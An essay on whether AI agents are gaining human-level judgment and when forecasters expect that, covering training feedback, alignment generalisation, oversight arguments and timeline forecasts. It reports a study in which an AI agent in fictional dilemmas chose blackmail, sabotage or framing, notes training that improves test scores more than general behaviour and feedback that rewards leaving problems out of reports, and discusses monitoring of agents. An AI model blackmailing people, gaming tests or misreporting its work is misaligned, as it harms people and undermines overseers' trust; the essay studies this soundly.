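If Dana writes back, "Why did you book this without Omar?", the agent's developer gets feedback that most test tasks lack. A company whose agents work for millions of people could in principle learn from far more of these corrections than any person gets in a career.

But outcomes are noisy evidence of which strategy is better. Suppose one way of handling a type of decision works 60% of the time and another works 70% of the time. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 350 outcomes of each, or 700 in total, to tell them apart reliably. A manager who makes one such decision a month would need almost 60 years. A company could collect that many outcomes in a day if the decisions were similar enough to compare, as decisions about moving meetings may be. Decisions about which product to drop are rarer and differ much more from each other.

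The results can also arrive late. If a decision takes a year to prove right or wrong, the best agents' time horizons will have doubled about three times by then, at the rate METR currently estimates. The feedback may still be useful, but it will be about choices made by an agent much weaker than the current best.

The feedback is also biased towards mistakes that people notice. If Dana never finds out that the agent skipped an attachment, the run looks like a success, and training on it would reward leaving the problem out of the report. AI companies have published little about how much their models gain from real use, so it is hard to say how serious these problems are.

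People learn judgment from far fewer than 700 outcomes, partly because they can work out why a decision failed. A new assistant can learn to check for absences from one awkward meeting without Omar. An agent that could learn from explanations as well as results would need much less data.

### Memory and unwritten knowledge

Some apparent failures of judgment are caused by missing information, which training on other tasks would not supply. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, solved less than half as many database tasks when it had to work out what information it lacked and ask for it. An agent with a good memory would have fewer gaps, because it would already know that Omar prepares the figures and that Dana would rather postpone a meeting than hold a pointless one.

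Memory can mislead an agent when old notes are wrong. Coding agents already seem to rely on outdated parts of their conversations after conditions change. A good colleague realises when something they remember no longer applies, and a larger memory doesn't give an agent that skill.

Much of what a colleague knows was never written down. Some of it is what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which he summed up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognise a face among thousands without being able to explain how.

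Tacit knowledge is a serious obstacle to writing rubrics, since experts can't list criteria they can't express, but it is less of an obstacle to learning from examples. Neural networks learned to recognise faces from labelled photographs, even though nobody had written down complete rules for doing it.

But the examples have to exist. Over five years, Dana's assistant learned partly from corridor conversations and from Dana's expression when meetings went badly. An agent that sees only calendars and emails gets none of this. Companies could record more of what happens at work, but staff may object, and people may stop saying the most useful things once they know an agent is listening.

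### Do trained habits carry over to new situations?

Nobody can train an agent on every situation it will face, so better judgment has to generalise to new ones. Anthropic has tested this most directly on ethical behaviour. In a study by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 acted as an agent in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time. The researchers then trained it on different kinds of examples, measuring the amount in tokens (short pieces of text).

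| Training examples | Amount | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more of the AI's ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations advising people on their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training the model on examples of good actions alone helped little, even when the situations closely resembled the test. Including the reasons for those actions worked much better. Training on conversations in which the model advised a person facing a dilemma worked just as well with a small fraction of the text, even though the model took no actions itself. The model trained on these conversations also did best in a separate, broader audit of behaviour.

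Training on near-copies of the test was riskier. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Its test result had improved much more than its general behaviour.

Other results are less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote for another Anthropic team in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs made no substantial difference in realistic chat and agent tests. The training did affect behaviour in settings close to the documents, but these effects tended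 to vanish after the model learned to reason. By contrast, in Anthropic's study, training on fictional stories and documents about Claude's constitution had cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and gains from such documents survived later reinforcement learning.

The two companies used different models and documents, so these results don't strictly contradict each other. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of training had only narrow effects, and that success depended heavily on the quality of the examples. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to better fit its constitution, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. It therefore seems possible for training to carry over widely, but developers can't assume it will.

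Even the good results concern an easy kind of judgment, because most people would quickly see that an office agent shouldn't blackmail an engineer. Dana's dilemma is harder because the agent has to decide whether Omar's absence matters more than a deadline, and it could have excellent values and still not know the answer.

### The case that the gap will close

Agents' success has risen by about as much on METR's messier tasks as on its cleaner ones, and OpenAI's records of real work suggest a 50% horizon that doubles about every five months. If agents keep improving at roughly the same rate on messy work as on clean work, they will still reach the human standard on messy work, but later. Better memory should remove some of the remaining failures, since many happen because agents lack information.

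The most striking evidence comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Mathematicians had failed to prove it for more than 160 years, so Alpöge, Claude or both had to choose an approach that would work as well as execute it carefully.

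In this case, Alpöge and Claude share the credit for that choice. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

OpenAI's October results involved less guidance. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, about 9%, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026).

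In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder found that counterexamples, which can reward a long search more than insight, made up only a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

### Why mathematics may be a special case

In mathematics, a checker can tell for certain whether a finished proof is right. Some invented numbers show how much this helps. Suppose a proof requires ten choices in a row, each with five options, only one of which works. Someone who chooses at random gets all ten right once in about ten million attempts. Someone with good instincts, who makes each choice correctly half the time, succeeds once in about a thousand:

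0.2¹⁰ ≈ 1/9,800,000 and 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 1/1,000

With a thousand independent attempts and a perfect checker, the person with good instincts has a 62% chance of finding the proof, while the other person still has almost none. The checker can't replace judgment, so AI's results are evidence that training can teach a model which approaches look promising. But the checker greatly reduces how good that judgment has to be. With one attempt and no checker, the person with good instincts would succeed only 0.1% of the time.

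OpenAI's 9% is impressive for the same reason. A model that makes progress on one open problem in 11 is very valuable when a failed attempt wastes only computing time and the successes can be checked. A manager with that success rate would soon lose the job. Dana's agent can't hold the budget meeting a thousand times to find the best version, and some of its mistakes, such as giving up the last free room, can't be undone.

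The mathematicians had also decided what counted as success before Claude started. The problem, the Riemann hypothesis, stayed the same throughout, and Claude didn't have to ask whether a slightly different theorem would be acceptable. Results like these are therefore little evidence of whether agents notice changes, ask about gaps or know when to stop. That same autumn, when something changed partway through coding tasks, the strongest agents still failed most of those they could otherwise complete.

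The evidence suggests that training will probably keep improving the parts of judgment that help an agent reach a checkable result, such as choosing an approach and abandoning a bad one. It helps much less with weighing priorities or recognising that the goal has become wrong, unless developers find good ways to grade those skills.

### Is human judgment required in principle?

In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems serving human purposes will always need human judgment, however capable they become. Their argument combines claims about what a system can know with claims about who may decide. The two need separate treatment because only the first concerns ability.

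The first claim is that an agent's own record may not show whether it is still serving its goal. Suppose a coding agent has to update a service and identifies it by a nickname, which might point to a different service. Every instruction, action and reply in the record could be the same whether the agent updated the right service or the wrong one. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help.

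The next claim rests on Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). An agent could simulate some program and switch to a different goal if that program ever stops. A program that could always tell whether such an agent will keep its goal forever could also tell whether the simulated program will stop, which Turing ruled out. So no program can certify every possible agent in advance, and Li and colleagues conclude that checks have to continue while agents work.

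The spacing of those checks depends on how reliable the agent is. If each step is correct with probability at least p, and the chance of an error-free stretch must be at least τ, the longest stretch allowed between checks is

L* = ln τ / ln p, rounded down

With τ at 50%, an agent that is 95% reliable per step needs a check every 13 steps. An agent that is 99% reliable needs one every 68 steps, and one that is 99.9% reliable needs one every 692. This part of the argument implies that more reliable agents need less checking.

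The remaining claims are about authority. The person or institution an agent works for has the right to set and revise its goal, and some decisions need a person who is accountable for them. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own false statement about a discount, and a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument.

| Claim | What it concerns | Does it require a person? |
|---|---|---|
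| The record may not show whether the agent has kept its goal | Information | No. A database, a sensor or a verified identity could settle it |
| No program can certify every agent for all time | Limits of computation | No. Nobody has shown that people can do it either |
| Errors build up between checks | Reliability | No. Automatic checks can work if they are good enough |
| Only the principal may set or revise the goal | Authority | Yes, as long as people keep that authority |
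| Some decisions need someone who answers for them | Responsibility | Yes, where the rules require it |

Li and colleagues accept much of this. They say that machines can take over execution and routine checking, and that outside information can come from data or sensors. Their proof about records would also apply to a person who saw only the same record. The theorem about the future covers all possible agents over unlimited time, but a developer usually wants to know whether one agent will behave well for a week, and can sometimes find out by simulation.

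So the conclusion that people are indispensable rests on the claims about authority. Those claims could hold even if agents had better judgment than any person. A company's owners can keep the right to approve a merger even if their advisers understand it better. A society could also decide to give some of that authority to machines. The argument therefore supports keeping people in charge of goals, but it isn't evidence about whether agents will match human judgment.

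Keeping a person in charge also doesn't guarantee good decisions. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. They also give a formula for the maximum risk that at least one check leaves an error in place. For 100 steps that are each 95% reliable, with a check every 13 steps, that risk is at most 3.8% if each check corrects 99% of the errors that reach it, and at most 56% if each corrects 80%.

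The agent could become better than Dana at predicting whether a meeting without Omar will be useful. But the decision whether to miss the budget deadline would still be Dana's, and the agent would need enough judgment to recognise that and ask.

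## When do forecasters expect the gap to close, and how good have their forecasts been?

Published forecasts for when AI will match human experts range from 2027 to 2050. Few mention judgment, but most concern a milestone that would require a lot of it, such as replacing the best AI researchers. Forecasters have usually underestimated progress on tasks that are easy to measure. That record is a much weaker guide to progress on judgment, because almost nobody has published a checkable forecast about it.

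### What do the forecasts predict?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines its milestones partly by what a company would choose. A company with an "automated coder" would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). A company with a "superhuman AI researcher" would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* also forecasts a "top-expert-dominating AI", which would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks.

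A company might prefer the AI researchers even if they had worse judgment than the best people, since it could run thousands of fast copies. The group's forecasting model uses a stricter standard, under which the AI must be as good as the best human researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives March 2028 as the company's target, rather than a forecast, for an automated AI researcher. OpenAI will decide for itself whether it has met that target. In September it said it had met its earlier goal of an "automated research intern". The next month, its agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they worked on without help.

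The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence sooner than he did earlier in 2026, when he would have put it at least most of a decade away. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) gives AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason for the change. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil still expected a longer wait. The most distant dates come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions.

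| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | Matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
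| Patel | November 2026 | Matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | About a 20% chance before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Panel of experts | April–May 2026 | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 |
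| Panel of superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median of 2047 |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. The panel answered before most of AI's big results in mathematics and on the assumption that the milestone would arrive this century. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. But Erdil and the AI Futures Project forecast similar things in the same month, and Erdil's probability is lower even though it covers an extra year.

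The forecast of Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, falls between the two. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Turning a time horizon into a date

A forecaster who starts from time horizons has to choose the horizon H at which an AI could do the job in question, then count the doublings from the current horizon h. If the doubling time is D months, the wait is

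D × log₂(H/h)

METR's November estimates put h at about 40 hours and D at 3.6 months, but H is largely a guess. Cotra points out that very few tasks inherently take a year. Most large software projects may be bundles of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, agents that could consistently complete 80-hour tasks might handle a project of any size, with some agents managing others.

Cotra doubts that this would fully work. People on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who lack that understanding might itself take two months. Deciding how to divide it takes judgment, so a forecaster's choice of H depends on how much judgment they expect agents to have.

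| Required horizon | Doublings from 40 hours | Date if every doubling takes 3.6 months | Date if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours (two working weeks) | 1 | March 2027 | March 2027 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 5.6 | July 2028 | March 2028 |
| 200,000 hours (100 working years) | 12.3 | July 2030 | January 2029 |
| Any length at all | Infinitely many | Never | November 2029 |

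The last column is for forecasters who expect the doublings to get faster. They reason that an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which doubling at a steady rate would never reach. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take 3.6/0.1 = 36 months. The 10% is invented, but the choice of column greatly changes the forecast for long horizons.

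Lifland and colleagues call these weaknesses "huge". They don't know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. In August they switched to giving most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. The wait for an automated coder is then

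D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

where u is today's uplift and U is the uplift an automated coder would provide. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. That gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

This method's weakness is that nobody knows today's uplift. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April, while METR's trial with programmers suggested between 1.04 and 1.2 and probably underestimated the benefit. If Kokotajlo's other two numbers stay the same, an uplift of 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and 1.04 moves it to spring 2030.

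The three authors also adjusted their models' results for things the models leave out. Their median dates for an automated coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070.

### Research taste

Faster coding speeds up AI research only to a point, because a company has limited chips for running experiments. The AI Futures Project's model therefore has a separate quantity for research taste, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. This is contextual judgment applied to AI research. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* treats it as a multiplier on computing power, since a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same chips.

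In the model, the best human researcher gets about four times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher, so 250 of the best researcher's experiments are worth 1,000 of the median researcher's. The best researcher is about three standard deviations above the median, and the model continues the same curve beyond the human range:

value per experiment = 4^(s/3)

where s is the number of standard deviations above the median. An AI six standard deviations above the median would get 16 times as much from each experiment, and one nine above would get 64 times as much. No human researcher is that far above the median, so nobody can check whether experiments 64 times as valuable are possible.

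That matters most for what happens after AI overtakes the best researchers. When it overtakes them depends more on how quickly its taste improves, which is the most important assumption for anyone interested in judgment. The group originally estimated this speed from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. In effect, it assumed that AI would get better at choosing experiments about as fast as it had at skills people already knew how to score. On the model's scale, Lifland now puts the speed at 2.3, Halstead at 2.69 and Kokotajlo at 3, so even these close collaborators differ by up to 30%.

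Some early evidence supports fast progress. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" at research taste. Lifland raised two estimates after seeing the group's work. But the test used tasks with verifiable answers, and research taste matters most when nobody can verify the answer for months.

Anthropic has tried to test the harder kind with TASTE, a benchmark of which research proposals experienced AI safety researchers prefer. It measures how often a model agrees with the researchers and concentrates on cases where they agree with one another, because the other cases have no clear right answer. This is sensible for a test, but it leaves out the proposals that divide experts.

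Choosing between proposals is also easier than running a project. The agents in the shadow evaluations went wrong once they had results to interpret, so an AI could match experts on a test of individual choices and still be a much worse researcher.

Forecasters have sometimes assumed that AI agents would develop taste as their coding improved. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, two authors expected the first superhuman coder to have at least as much research taste as the median researcher at a leading AI company. In August, Halstead reasoned in the opposite direction, taking the P-Zero result as a sign that human-level coding was also nearer. Both inferences require execution and judgment to improve together.

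### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

If AI speeds up the research that improves AI, forecasts that extend past trends will give dates that are too late. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small METR team spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, studying whether this was happening at Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data, including test results for unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate.

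*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate (March 2024 to October 2025). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build its successors. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

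Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was. Another is that its models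 are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI itself is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Taking 80% of METR's estimate on a logarithmic scale gives nearly the same number:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

The same calculation gives 1.23 at the low end of METR's range and 2.41 at the high end. The low figure is within the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 that, according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected this year.

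Google DeepMind reported the opposite result in October. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the lab found no significant speed-up in its progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview at the end of November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026).

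These statements can be compatible if research is getting harder, because AI could then help a lot and still only keep progress at its old speed. The two companies could also differ. Both used their own indexes, and an outside team examined only Anthropic.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, cites DeepMind's catching up as evidence against a large speed-up from AI. Six months earlier, DeepMind's best public model was far behind its rivals', but by November its models were competitive. That would be odd if better internal AI were the main reason a company was ahead. Tadepalli concedes that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

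Tadepalli also suggests a different explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, which is that the computing power used for experiments may have grown faster than usual. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not for experiments. In one of Greenblatt's models, doubling the usual growth rate of computing power for experiments would make progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

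The help from AI may be modest too. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with the latest model. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of a team's headcount. Tadepalli calculates that this answer implies each researcher works about 1.3 times as fast, while overall progress is only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Multiplying the speed-up in overall progress by the 1.24 from experimental computing gives about 1.4, which is within METR's range. This estimate is rough because nobody outside Anthropic knows how much experimental computing it added.

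### How much should one report move a forecast?

METR's report was the biggest reason that the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the three, gave a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The new update reports that by 10 November all its authors thought one would probably arrive in 2027.

They reached this view by four methods. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. Extending recent growth in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research it has automated gave late 2027, and extending its employees' estimates of their speed-up gave mid-2028. All four methods rely heavily on data from Anthropic, so their agreement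 is less reassuring than it would be if they were independent.

The August version of the model had also treated such a large speed-up as very unlikely. Its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. Suppose that the chance was 4%, and that a report like METR's was five times as likely if the speed-up was real as if it wasn't. The chance after reading the report would then be

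(0.04 × 5)/(0.04 × 5 + 0.96) ≈ 17%

To raise the probability from 4% to 50%, the report would have to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up was real as if it wasn't. An estimate with a range of 1.3 to 3 and mostly redacted evidence seems too weak to support that increase. The forecasters can answer that the 4% came from a model they now think was wrong, and that METR saw evidence it couldn't publish. They are still looking for what went wrong with the model and describe the new analysis as highly preliminary.

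### From AI research to everything else

Even if AI becomes the best AI researcher in 2027, it won't necessarily be better than people at everything else soon afterwards. Tadepalli thinks the main disagreement about superintelligence is whether it would be, and METR's report contains no evidence on that question.

The forecasts imply very different times for AI to go from matching the best AI researchers to matching the best experts in every field. The AI Futures Project thinks this could take less than a year, given its 35–65% chance of an AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Patel's dates imply around two years.

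Forecasters who give early dates assume that an automated researcher could quickly work out how to train good judgment in law, management or medicine. According to Tadepalli, people who expect a longer wait usually reply that progress in other fields depends on things outside the AI company, such as collecting data from those fields. A faster researcher would still have to wait five years for the result of a five-year business decision, but it might find a way to learn from far fewer results, as people do. The biggest source of disagreement between forecasts of 2027 and the 2040s is therefore whether good judgment needs a lot of slow, real-world feedback.

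### How good were earlier forecasts?

On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The median was a little above the long-run trend because growth might have sped up. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, so reaching the median would take only one doubling in the remaining ten months. By 5 March, Cotra thought the January forecast was much too low and guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours.

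METR measured about 40 hours in November, which is at Cotra's 80th percentile. The January median was 0.74 doublings too low, or less than three months of progress at the current rate. The March guess was at least 1.3 doublings too high, so the correction seems to have overshot. The result isn't final, because the year has a few weeks left and METR's new suite contains different tasks. If the measurement could be off by a factor of two either way, the true figure is between 20 and 80 hours, a range that includes the January median but not the March guess.

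Greenblatt's expectations have also been wrong in both directions. In August 2025, Greenblatt wrote that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for a horizon of eight hours by that point. GPT-5 had just come out with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short. A few months later, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Claude Opus 4.5 and a new version of Codex were significantly above expectations, and Opus 4.6 then beat expectations that had already risen.

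The AI Futures Project has graded its own best-known forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which described month by month how AI might become superhuman by the end of 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the estimate to about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70–90%.

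That is a good result for such a detailed scenario, and its errors were mostly in predicting too much progress. The group calculated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace. By November, however, Lifland and colleagues thought that AI's contribution to AI research was five months ahead of the scenario.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August the median was down to November 2027. The date moved about two years in well under a year, which is a reason to treat the current one as provisional too.

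Benjamin Todd compared a wider set of forecasts, covering 18 months, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, would be only 32% by the end of the year, but models reached 94% by September.

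This is a limited reason to discount the Forecasting Research Institute's late dates. Todd found that AI experts had forecast better than superforecasters, yet the panel's experts gave a later date than its superforecasters. Also, forecasters who underestimated next year's test scores won't necessarily be wrong by the same proportion about an event more than 20 years away.

### Does this record apply to judgment?

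Todd's examples are a test score and a revenue figure, and Cotra's forecast was about software tasks, most of which are scored automatically. Forecasters choose such questions because everyone can agree on the answer within a year or two. These questions also tend to involve the work that AI companies can most easily train models to do. Forecasters could therefore have underestimated progress on these tasks without underestimating progress in judgment.

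In one small example, the shadow evaluations, most of the collaborators who made a prediction underestimated how well the agents would execute the work. Correcting that error would not have helped them predict that reviewers would reject the papers for poor research decisions.

If forecasters are wrong about when AI will match humans at execution, how much they should revise their forecast for judgment depends on how the two are connected. Suppose a forecaster expected human-level execution in 2030 and human-level judgment in 2035, but execution got there in 2027. If judgment always follows five years behind, the judgment forecast should move to 2032. If judgment depends on feedback that arrives at a pace unrelated to execution, 2035 may still be right. If automated researchers find a faster way to train judgment, even 2032 is too late. The forecaster can't tell which case is true from the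 error about execution alone, because it is the same in all three.

Forecasts of AI judgment would need milestones that come due sooner. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all about when "powerful AI" will arrive, but wishes the early 2027 forecast were more precise and came with intermediate predictions. For judgment, a forecaster could give a date by which METR's staff will find an AI-designed evaluation useful, or by which researchers with an unpublished paper will accept an agent's answer to the question their paper addresses. None of the forecasts in the table includes a date for either.
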